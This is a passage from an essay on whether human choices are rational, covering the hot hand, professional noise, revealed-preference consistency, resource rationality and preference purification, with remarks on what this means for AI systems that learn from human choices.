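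People also read too much into recent events. Bini and colleagues describe an experiment by Afrouzi and others (2023), who showed participants a series of past values and asked them to forecast the next ones. Each value depended partly on the one before and partly on chance:

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The number ρ measures persistence, or how much of a high or low value carries over to the next period. People forecast as if ρ were larger than it is. Suppose a series has an average of zero and a true persistence of 0.5. After a value of −10, the best forecast is −5, but someone who perceives a persistence of 0.8 will forecast −8. A saver with this bias would expect too much of a market fall to persist, and might therefore sell.

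Researchers who accuse people of bias can make statistical errors too. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky compared basketball players' shots after a run of hits with their shots after a run of misses. They found no reliable difference and concluded that the widespread belief in a "hot hand" was an illusion. The finding became a textbook example of people seeing patterns in random events. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the 1985 study's method was biased against finding a hot hand.

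Three tosses of a fair coin show the problem. For each of the eight possible sequences, we can calculate the share of heads among the tosses right after a head. Two sequences have no such toss. In the other six, the shares are 1, ½, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair. Likewise, in a short record, a player whose hits came purely by chance would on average appear to shoot worse after a hit. Players who appeared to shoot equally well after hits and misses were therefore doing better than chance. After correcting for this, Miller and Sanjurjo found evidence of a hot hand in the original shooting data. Fans may still exaggerate it, but they were not wrong to believe it exists.

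### How much do professionals disagree?

Noise is harder to notice than bias because it shows up only when several people judge the same case, which organisations seldom arrange. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one exception in *Noise* (2021). Executives at an insurance company wrote realistic cases. Underwriters, who set premiums, and claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, then assessed them independently.

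The auditors compared pairs of employees who had assessed the same case, and divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. If one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700, the difference is $7,200, which is 55% of the $13,100 average. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters. The company's executives had expected it to be closer to 10%.

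An audit like this does not require anyone to know the correct premium. It shows that at least one underwriter in each pair must be far from that premium, but not which one. The result comes from one unnamed company and written cases, so other professions could do better or worse. Still, it weakens any comparison that uses one professional as the benchmark for an AI system. If a system's premium differed from an underwriter's by 40%, it would be closer to hers than a typical colleague's premium is. Averaging the judgements of many underwriters would give a steadier benchmark, though it would keep any bias they share.

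### How consistent are ordinary choices?

The framing and Allais experiments use questions that their designers picked because they expected people to fail. Choices that were not picked for that reason would give a fairer estimate of how consistent people are. Economists make such estimates by looking at what people buy as prices change.

Suppose a shopper buys only tea and coffee. In one week tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and she buys 2 units of tea and 4 of coffee. In another week tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and she buys 4 units of tea and 2 of coffee.

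| | Cost of 2 tea and 4 coffee | Cost of 4 tea and 2 coffee | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea costs 1, coffee costs 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 tea and 4 coffee |
| Tea costs 2, coffee costs 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 tea and 2 coffee |

In each week she spends 10 on one basket when she could have bought the other for 8. Her first purchase therefore reveals a preference for the first basket, and her second reveals the opposite preference. If she always likes having more of something, no single utility function is consistent with both purchases.

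She violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a chain of purchases shows that a person considers one basket at least as good as another, that person must never buy the second at prices where the first would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function explains all of them.

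The consistency score measures the size of a violation, whereas a pass-or-fail test would treat a shopper who wasted a penny like one who wasted half her income. The score is the largest fraction e, between 0 and 1, at which the contradictions disappear when we count a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. In this example, her purchases contradict each other as long as the reduced budget, 10e, is more than 8. At e = 0.8, each rejected basket costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither purchase shows a strict preference and the contradiction disappears. Her score is therefore 0.80, which loosely means that her inconsistency wastes up to a fifth of her budget.

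In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues used this score to test 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed every time. Participants knew that a computer would pick one of the accounts at random, with equal chances, and that only the points in that account would count. At the end, the computer chose one of the 25 rounds, and the participant received €0.25 for every point earned in it.

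The mean score was 0.881, so the researchers had to shrink budgets by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with higher incomes or more education scored somewhat higher. The largest gap was between age groups, with older participants scoring about five percentage points lower than younger ones.

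A high score does not mean that the choices were sensible. A participant who put every point into the first account, whatever the exchange rate, would score a perfect 1. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so in the many rounds where the first account had the worse exchange rate, she would get fewer points for the same odds. To check for this, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of each person's 25 choices, with the two accounts swapped. Anyone who cares only about payoffs and odds should remain just as consistent. The mean score fell to 0.733, which suggests that many people who were fairly consistent were accepting lower payoffs for the same odds.

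The scores are also related to wealth. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. The main estimate comes from 517 households and has a wide margin of error. Choi and colleagues interpret the link as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. Their interpretation is more credible because the estimate barely changed when they added measures of other possible causes. But the study is correlational, so an unmeasured trait such as patience or care with details could still affect both scores and wealth.

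Supermarket records show how people choose outside experiments. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) studied two years of food purchases by 494 households in a large city in the American Midwest. It measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. In the tea and coffee example, a trader could buy each basket for 8 in the week when it is cheap and sell it to the shopper for 10 in the week when she wants it. He makes 4 in total from a shopper who spends 20, so the money pump index is 20%, which agrees with the consistency score of 0.80. The two measures can differ when a contradiction involves more than two baskets, because the consistency score depends only on the choice where the shopper could have saved the smallest share of her spending, while the index adds up the possible savings from all the choices.

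Of the 494 households, 396 contradicted themselves at least once, but the amounts were small. The typical index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average month's $213, and few households went much above 10%. As in the Dutch experiment, older, poorer and less educated households were less consistent.

Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were perfectly consistent and that the contradictions came from errors in the recorded prices. Many shoppers, for example, used coupons that the shelf prices did not reflect. The researchers acknowledge, however, that their test is too lenient. They also simulated households that divided their spending at random, and found that only three or four in 494 would violate the axiom. They argue that random spending is a poor model of irrational behaviour, since it can look very close to rational. But if random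 shoppers nearly always pass the test, passing it is little evidence of rationality, and the small amounts in the real data are weaker evidence of good decision-making than they first appear.

These fairly high scores are compatible with the failures in the framing experiments, partly because the consistency score sets a lower standard. It requires only a complete and transitive ranking of baskets and does not test independence, so a person who makes the Allais choices could still have a perfect score. Choi and colleagues also presented all 25 problems in the same format, so participants had no change of wording to react to. The evidence suggests only that people are fairly consistent when they make the same simple kind of choice repeatedly, and inconsistent in predictable ways when its description changes. A saver who always sees her pension on the same screen, with losses in red, might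 therefore sell very consistently, but choose differently if the screen showed the same pension as a gain on what she had paid in.

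## Are the departures mistakes, or is the ideal the wrong standard?

Psychologists mostly agree that people fail these tests, but since the 1970s they have argued with one another and with philosophers about what the failures mean. Someone who departs from rational choice theory may have made a mistake, she may have taken a shortcut because a better answer wasn't worth the effort, or the theory may be wrong about what rationality requires. An AI system that learns from human choices needs to treat these cases differently, because correcting for a mistake could help the person, but overriding a sensible choice would harm her.

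### Good enough

Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, objected in the 1950s that rational choice theory requires more than any human mind can do. Suppose the saver's best portfolio depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about the future, such as whether interest rates will rise. Those facts have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, more than a trillion, and an exact calculation of expected utility may need a probability and an outcome for each one. Faster computers help only a little. Drawing exact conclusions from a Bayesian network, a standard model of how uncertain facts depend on each other, is NP-hard, and no known method solves every NP-hard problem and stays fast as the problems grow.

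Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough, looking at the options one at a time, and taking the first that qualifies. If the saver wants a fund that charges less than 0.3% a year and invests in at least 20 countries, she can stop reading the list as soon as she finds one. If the list had run in the opposite order, she might have picked a different fund, so her choice depends on the order of the list, which has nothing to do with how well a fund suits her pension. An economist who recorded both choices could call them inconsistent. But reading about all 3,000 funds might well be a worse use of her time than stopping at the first one that meets her criteria.

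### The case that people really do err

Kahneman and Tversky thought that heuristics usually serve people well but also lead to severe and predictable errors. *Reason and Rationality*, an overview of the debate, describes a bleaker interpretation often associated with their tradition. On this view, ordinary people lack the competence to reason correctly about many kinds of problem, so they have to rely on simple heuristics that lead them astray.

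The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West defended a more hopeful version in 2000. They think that people often reason badly but can learn to do better, and they tested four ways of explaining the errors away:

- People know the right method but had a momentary lapse.
- The right method needs more memory or computing power than they have.
- The experimenter applied the wrong norm.
- The participants understood the question differently from the experimenter.

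A famous problem about a woman named Linda illustrates the last of these. Participants read that Linda is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. But when the two options appear together, participants may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. If so, their answer is sensible for the question they understood, which is not the one they were asked.

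Stanovich and West tested such explanations by comparing individuals. Students' performance on different problems correlated at between 0.25 and 0.40. Momentary lapses would not produce such a correlation, so they cannot be the main cause of the errors. The researchers then compared the students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

| Task | What the standard answer requires | Correlation with SAT score |
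|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judging whether a conclusion follows, even when it is plainly false ("All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk") | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| Four-card selection | Turning over the cards that could disprove a rule | 0.39 |
| Statistical reasoning | Trusting a large survey of car buyers over one friend's vivid story | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| Judging past decisions | Ignoring how a decision happened to turn out | 0.17 |

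They take these correlations as evidence for the standard answers. They borrow a principle from Slovic and Tversky, who suggested in 1974 that a rule is probably sound if people accept it more readily the better they understand it. If the standard answers were wrong, the more able students would be making more mistakes than the less able ones, which would be very odd. Some students of modest ability also gave the standard answer on every task, so the answers were within human capacity.

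Factors other than intelligence could explain much of the difference in how well people reason. A combined score on seven tasks correlated with the SAT at 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation between students. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* gives correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 for various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and concludes that intelligence does not prevent irrational thought. So an expert's intelligence does not guarantee that her decisions make a good benchmark.

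Some of the same research supports the critics. Stanovich and West gave students a version of the Harvard question about a positive test for a rare disease, where Bayes' rule gives about 2%. The students who said 90% or more had higher ability scores than those who gave a low answer. By the researchers' own principle, that counts against the Bayesian answer, and several philosophers have argued that a disease's overall frequency has no clear relevance to a particular patient. But the patient in the question was chosen at random, so the overall frequency clearly does apply. The abler students were therefore wrong, which suggests that ability is only a rough guide to the right norm. A sceptic might add that academics write both the entrance exams and the reasoning problems, so high scorers may just be good at working out what academics want.

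### Could any experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show human reasoning to be irrational. In his view, the norms of reasoning get their authority from intuitions about particular cases. Philosophers and statisticians build a system of rules that fits these intuitions, much as linguists build a grammar from native speakers' judgements about which sentences sound right. But the intuitions come from the same competence that ordinary people use when they reason, so a theory that found this competence defective would undermine its own foundations. Cohen concluded that people's underlying competence must be rational, and that their errors come from lapses, misleading questions or a lack of mathematical training.

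His argument works best for the Allais choices, in which most people violate the independence axiom. Slovic and Tversky gave participants written arguments for and against the axiom. The participants found the arguments against it at least as convincing, and few changed their choices to follow it. Other studies had more mixed results. Still, if people understand an axiom and keep rejecting it, anyone who calls them irrational has to justify the axiom without relying on those people's intuitions.

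The argument is much weaker for framing effects. People are more likely to choose the same way under both descriptions when they have to take more time or give reasons, so their considered judgement supports the norm that their quick choices violate. Cohen may well be right that human judgement is the source of the norm, but a person's judgements can conflict, and then the person has to give up at least one of them.

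Letting reflective intuition settle what is rational also risks counting errors as rational. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people, even after reflection, would endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is "due" to land heads after a run of tails. The fallacy would be rational for them under that standard, though it gives them no better chance of predicting the next toss.

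Stanovich and West also noticed that the critics dispute a norm only when most people violate it. Kahneman had joked in 1981 that such critics recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". But psychologists do make errors, and one error in research on the hot hand went uncorrected for more than thirty years.

### The hot hand again

In the earlier example of three coin tosses, the share of heads after a head averaged 5/12, not 1/2. Across the eight possible sequences, eight tosses follow a head, and four of those land heads, which is half. The average is lower because a researcher who works out a share for each sequence and then averages the shares gives every sequence equal weight, however many tosses follow a head in it. Three heads in a row contribute two successes but count no more than a head followed by two tails, which contributes one failure.

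Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, calculated how this affects the original basketball experiment. In 1985, 26 players from Cornell University's teams took up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which they were expected to hit about half. If hits came purely by chance, a player's success rate would on average appear 8 percentage points lower after three hits in a row than after three misses. The players' actual rate was about 3 points higher after three hits. Correcting each player's result separately raised the average difference to 13 points, slightly more than the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season. The correction also raised the number of players who shot better after three hits than after three misses from 15 to 19, out of the 25 for whom the comparison was possible.

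The correction has survived, but it is less clear how much it proves. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, tested the same players with a method that accounts for the chance of a false positive when running 26 tests at once. Only one player, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row, clearly departed from chance. They conclude that shooting is not always random for every player, but that the four controlled experiments they examined are too small to measure how strong the hot hand is. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether fans exaggerate it.

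There is some evidence that observers can detect a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo cite a reanalysis of bets placed during the 1985 experiment, in which players hit about 7 points more often when bettors had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professional players who hadn't watched the test ranked their teammates by how much they improved after three hits, and the rankings agreed fairly well with the results.

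A developer who graded an AI system against the textbooks of those decades would have marked it down for a belief that was probably true.

### Rules that suit their surroundings

Simon compared rationality to a pair of scissors, with the mind's capacities as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed the environmental side into a theory of ecological rationality. He judges a heuristic by how well it performs in the conditions where people use it, and considers consistency with the axioms a poor substitute.

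His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose you have to guess which of two German cities is larger. You check the most reliable cue first, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. If only one does, you choose that city and ignore everything else you know. Otherwise, you move to the next cue.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues together, on 20 real-world prediction problems. On the data used to set up both methods, regression got 77% of comparisons right and take-the-best got 75%. On new data, take-the-best did better, with 71% right against 68% for regression. It looked up only 2.4 cues on average, while regression used 7.7.

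Ignoring information can help because a prediction can go wrong in more than one way:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias here is the gap between a method's average estimate and the truth, and variance is how much its estimates change from one sample of data to another. Suppose the true value is 100. A crude rule that always answers 97 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9, ignoring the noise that no method can remove. A flexible model that is right on average, but whose estimates have a standard deviation of 5, has an average squared error of 25, so the crude rule is more accurate. With four times as much data, the flexible model's standard deviation would typically halve to 2.5 and its average squared error would fall to 6.25, making it more accurate than the crude rule. Simple rules therefore tend to do well when data are scarce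 or unreliable.

In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal published a study testing 14 models for choosing investments against the rule of splitting money equally between all the options. None of the models did consistently better than the rule. The researchers estimated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split between 25 assets.

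None of this shows that people use the right heuristic in the right place. The saver's rule of selling after a fall protects her when the market is deteriorating rapidly but costs her money when it is recovering, as Elkind and colleagues found for American households. To defend the rule on ecological grounds, someone would have to show that she mostly faces markets it suits, or can recognise them when they arrive. Gigerenzer's approach lets us test this with evidence, which seems to me its main advantage over Cohen's.

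### The cost of thinking

Resource rationality develops the other blade of the scissors, the limits of the mind. Lieder (2020) defines it as reasoning and deciding with the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, and adapts the idea from earlier work on AI programs with limited computing power. In simplified form, the value of a mental strategy h is

V(h) = E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of the time and effort h takes]

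and a resource-rational person uses the strategy with the highest value among those her mind can run. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, claim that models of this kind can reconcile people's most impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality.

Anchoring is a good test of the claim. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they saw and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

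Stopping early can be the best policy if thinking takes effort. Suppose a person's first guess is 80 units from the truth and each step of thought halves the remaining error. Each unit of error costs her a penny, and each step takes effort worth 8 pence to her. She does best to stop after three steps, when she is still 10 units off, because a fourth step would save her only 5 pence.

| Steps of thought | Remaining error | Cost of error and effort together |
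|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80p |
| 1 | 40 | 48p |
| 2 | 20 | 36p |
| 3 | 10 | 34p |
| 4 | 5 | 37p |

She should stop after three steps, with her estimate still 10 units too close to the anchor. An observer would see a systematic bias, but reducing it further would cost her more than it saved. If each unit of error cost 10 pence, she should take six steps and finish only 1.25 units too close. The model explains why people stop adjusting early better than it explains why they start from a number they just watched a wheel produce.

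A common objection is that this kind of reasoning can excuse any behaviour, because a theorist can always invent a penalty for thinking that makes the behaviour optimal. *Resource-rational analysis* acknowledges that infinitely many mechanisms can generate any given observation, so the danger is real. The theory escapes the objection only if researchers fix the penalties in advance and predict something new. The anchoring model makes such a prediction, that people will adjust further when errors carry a larger penalty and less when time does. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues varied the two penalties separately, and participants' adjustments changed in both predicted directions.

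That result supports the model of anchoring, but other biases need their own tests. The theory can also imply that people reason badly. A pension may be worth many years of income, which justifies a few hours of thought, so a saver who sells within five minutes of seeing a loss has probably thought too little. A defender could reply that quick reactions serve the saver well across her life as a whole, even if they fail her here. But if the defender may always widen the range of situations until the behaviour looks efficient, the earlier objection applies again.

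### An argument from ChatGPT's errors

An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, uses a machine to defend human reasoning. Its author gave classic tests to GPT-4, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 made several familiar errors:

- Asked which of two American cities had more people, it was 73% confident on average and right 53% of the time.
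- Asked to invent the results of fair coin tosses, it switched between heads and tails 61% of the time, when a real coin would switch half the time. People switch about 60% of the time.
- It judged whether a bag held mostly red or mostly green marbles from 20 draws, ten of each colour. It should have ended at 50%, but it gave mostly red a 61.5% chance when the reds came early and 35% when the greens did.

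GPT-4 made errors like these even though it works by calculating probabilities and its developers had optimised it heavily. Psychologists had taken such errors as evidence that people do not reason with probabilities. The author draws a cautious conclusion, that an optimised probabilistic system can make these errors, and a radical one, that the errors may even be signs of rationality.

The cautious conclusion is reasonable. The radical one is open to the objection that GPT-4 learned from text written by people, so it would reproduce their errors whether or not those errors were rational. The author replies that a mere copy would be no cleverer than the average internet user, whereas GPT-4 did far better than that on exams. But commenters on the essay pointed out that a system that predicts text learns to imitate many writers, including clever ones with ordinary biases. GPT-4's developers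 also optimised it to predict words, and the most accurate prediction of a biased person's writing will include the bias.

The city test has a separate weakness. The author deliberately chose pairs of cities with similar populations, and any reasoner with incomplete knowledge can look overconfident if the questions are tricky enough. Regardless of how GPT-4 performs, some human overconfidence may therefore come from the way experimenters choose their questions.

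### Sorting the departures

These arguments succeed against different targets, so a single verdict on human rationality would be misleading. It is more useful to sort the departures by how a person could defend them.

| Kind of departure | How to recognise it | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error by the person's own lights | She gives up the choice once she understands how she reached it. | Choosing differently when only the wording changes |
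| Sensible economy | A better answer would cost more effort than it is worth, and she tries harder when the stakes rise. | Taking the first adequate fund; small inconsistencies in food shopping |
| Disputed norm | People who understand the arguments still disagree. | The Allais choices; caution about unknown odds; gaps in preferences |

The food shoppers studied by Echenique and colleagues show how inconsistent choices can be a sensible way to save effort. Their inconsistencies typically amounted to $12.80 a month. If avoiding them took a household two extra hours of comparing prices each month, it would save $6.40 an hour, and many people would sensibly decide that wasn't worth their time.

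Regret isn't enough to show that someone erred by her own standards, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. A saver who sold just before the market recovered may regret a choice that was reasonable at the time. If she changes her mind after someone explains a flaw in her reasoning, that is better evidence of an error, though she may only be deferring to that person. People also persist in some errors after an explanation. Stanovich and West found that explaining the Bayesian answer to the rare-disease problem did little to change students' minds, but a doctor who gives the wrong probability still misinforms her patients, and she presumably wants to inform them correctly.

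The saver's habit of selling after every fall could belong in any row of the table. If she sells because she expects each fall to continue, and drops that belief when she sees how often past falls continued, she has made a mistake by her own standards. If she uses a stop-loss rule so that she doesn't have to watch the market, the rule may be a reasonable way to save effort, though that is doubtful with so much of her income at stake. And if she sells because she cannot assign a probability to a slump and wants the option with the better worst case, she has taken a position on a question that decision theorists still dispute.

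## Can a person's interests be worked out from inconsistent choices?

Joe eats at a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit, and he takes whichever is at the front of the counter. The order doesn't change how the food tastes or how it affects his health, so it gives him no good reason to switch. We might conclude that he makes a mistake on some days, but we wouldn't know which ones.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use an imaginary man, Joe, to show how little we can learn about a person's interests from an inconsistency in their choices. They also describe a real experiment. In 1990 Kahneman and two colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12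 among the sellers. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether the sellers valued it too highly or the choosers didn't value it enough.

Sometimes an outside fact shows that a choice was a mistake. Some households buy energy from a supplier that charges more than a rival for exactly the same product, because the tariffs are hard to compare. It seems safe to call that a mistake, since the suppliers can be ranked by price whatever the household thinks of them. In Joe's case, there is no similar outside fact by which to rank cake and fruit.

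Standard welfare economics measures how policies affect people's lives by inferring what is good for each person from her choices. Behavioural welfare economics tries to do this even when those choices are inconsistent.

### Keeping only the choices that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious method in 2007 and 2009. They separate the objects on a menu from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the setting that may sway a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. The position of the cake is one. Option x counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

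x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d), for every menu X that contains both x and y and every condition d

Here C(X, d) is the set of options that she is willing to choose from menu X under condition d.

The rule would rank cake above fruit only if Joe never took fruit when cake was available, but he takes fruit whenever it is in front. It doesn't rank fruit above cake either, because he takes cake whenever cake is in front. The rule therefore leaves the two unranked, but it can still rank them against other foods. If the cafeteria also sells a stale bun that Joe never takes when cake or fruit is available, the rule ranks both above the bun.

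The rule also can't rank options in a circle as long as the person always picks something, even if her choices between pairs go in a circle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. Offered all three, she could choose none of them, because each would rank below another.

The drawback is that a planner gets no help in many of the cases where she wants it. A saver who gives her agent one order in a calm month and the opposite in a crash is like Joe, at least if the crash changes only her mood and gives her no new information about the economy.

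Bernheim and Rangel suggest deleting suspect choices so that the rule can rank more options. A choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out her decision. For example, if a tourist in Britain looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus, we should not infer that she wanted to be hit. If Joe took the cake because a label falsely called it sugar-free, we could delete that choice too, and fruit would then rank above cake.

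The display is harder to deal with. Whichever food is at the front draws Joe's eye, so if this impairs his attention when he chooses cake, it also does when he chooses fruit. Discarding both choices leaves no evidence, and discarding only the cake choice requires a reason that applies to cake but not to fruit. The obvious candidate is an opinion about what Joe ought to eat.

### Choosing without error

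Many behavioural economists have been more ambitious and tried to reconstruct what a person would choose if nothing distorted her reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. The cafeteria example comes from its best-known advocates, the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. The director has to put something at the front, and she can't simply defer to her customers' preferences, because those depend on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", which they measure by what each customer would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

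In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker turned the idea into a calculation. For example, a doctor might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to survey questions about gambles with his health. The doctor fits prospect theory to his answers. She then resets the parameters for loss aversion and probability weighting to the values that expected utility theory requires, and uses the resulting model to choose the treatment.

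An example with money shows how much this can change. Suppose a woman refuses a coin flip that would win her 150 or lose her 100, and losses count 2.25 times as much for her as gains. If we leave out the other parts of prospect theory, the flip is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5

With losses and gains counted equally, it is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 25

The purifier would accept on her behalf a bet she turned down. That might be a correction if she had overestimated how bad losing would feel, but if she simply hates losing, the purifier has replaced her attitude to losing with a different one.

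Infante and colleagues have a similar doubt about the probability weights. Someone who makes the Allais choices behaves as if she had misjudged the odds, even though the experimenter told her what they were. If asked how likely an outcome is just after reading that it has a 1% chance, she would presumably say 1%. In their view, expected utility theory roughly describes what people choose, not how they reason, so departing from it doesn't prove that someone reasoned badly. They don't object to a doctor using the method to tidy up conflicting data because she has to decide somehow, but they do object if she claims to have found out what the patient really wanted.

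### A flawless reasoner at the counter

Their main objection begins with two requirements for purified preferences. The preferences must stay the same wherever the food is displayed, because the director needs a guide that doesn't depend on the display. They must also be Joe's own judgements, not a dietician's, because the director is supposed to respect his judgement. Since no fact outside Joe then guarantees that these preferences form a consistent ranking, Joe must have some way of reasoning that would always rank cake and fruit the same way if he followed it without error. According to Infante and colleagues, the purifiers never describe this reasoning.

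To see whether it has to exist, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of Joe's limits. He knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he has the self-control to act on any conclusion he reaches.

If his reasons favour fruit, he takes fruit, whatever the display. But his reasons may favour neither fruit nor cake, because he values both health and pleasure and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. He still feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front, and he can follow it without overlooking a fact, making an error of logic or showing weakness of will. His choices can therefore vary with the display just as Joe's do, and even a director who could predict them perfectly would not know whether to put the cake or the fruit in front.

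A purifier might answer that a rational person must have complete preferences. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking, perhaps by tossing a coin. Joe didn't toss the coin, so we'd have no reason to call the ranking his. The threat of a money pump doesn't help the purifier either if, as Thornley argues, people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves against one.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purifiers treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology does not support the idea that such an agent exists. There is no obvious reason to expect what Kahneman calls System 2, the slow and reflective side of the mind, to produce a complete set of preferences by itself, though some economists might identify it with this agent. System 2 evolved later than the automatic processes and may mostly assist them.

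All of this depends on a person's reasons failing to settle which option to choose. Infante and colleagues don't establish how often that happens, and sometimes the reasons clearly do settle the choice, as with the energy tariffs. Their argument still undermines the presumption that a consistent preference lies behind every inconsistent choice.

### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent. Suppose Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these ordinary facts as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

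Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks a person can be too much of a slave to his resolutions. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he would have been just as sorry if he could afford only the fruit. He weighs the same things differently in the two places because he is attending to different ones. If we asked him which place brings out his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time.

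They are right that regret at the mirror doesn't settle the question. But they have only stipulated that Joe regrets both choices. A researcher could check whether a real person does by asking him at the counter, at the mirror and several times in between. If he regretted the cake every time and never regretted the fruit, Hausman would have a good case. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) looks for a firmer basis in people's values and in the plans they stick to. That could give Joe a preference that the display doesn't affect, though the article concedes that such preferences don't apply to every choice.

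### Making the attitudes fit together

Another defence of purification relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however she came by them. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if we made his attitudes coherent while changing them as little as possible. The defence doesn't require that a hidden part of Joe had these preferences all along. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, knows that the choice is up to him, and intends to take cake anyway. Replacing his intention to take cake with an intention to take fruit would make his attitudes coherent.

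But Joe would be equally coherent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. A defender can choose between the two changes using outside evidence, such as the fact that good health is usually good for people. Hausman's view allows this, because he treats preferences as evidence about a person's welfare and denies that welfare consists in satisfying them. The reply is sensible, but it relies partly on a general opinion about what is good for people, which Joe may not share.

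In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) finds it more plausible to look for the preferences Joe would have if he were rational than for the preferences of an inner agent. But she argues that even these may be indeterminate, granting for the sake of argument that rational people must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Her example is someone who compares flats two at a time and prefers whichever is better in more respects.

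| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

She prefers D to C on size and commute, E to D on size and nature, and C to E on commute and nature, so her preferences form a circle. Transitivity requires her to revise at least one of them but doesn't determine which, and her desires for space, a short journey and greenery may not either. Perhaps she ought to settle on some consistent ranking, but to infer from this that one particular ranking was already right for her is the fallacy in Thoma's title.

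When Savage first met Allais's problem, he made the pair of choices that his own axioms forbid. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that, within each choice, only 11 of the tickets made any difference. He decided that he would not give up a guaranteed $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not dispute this, but they see no reason to think that his reflections led to the uniquely correct answer. Someone else might have reversed the first choice instead, so an economist who purified Savage's preferences before he had thought about the problem would have had to guess which choice to change.

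Such guesses may not be neutral. Thoma notes that Thaler and Sunstein tend to presume people really prefer the healthier option, and that the method of Bleichrodt and his colleagues favours risk neutrality. Both may be good policies, but an economist who adopts them is no longer just deferring to the person.

### Four axioms
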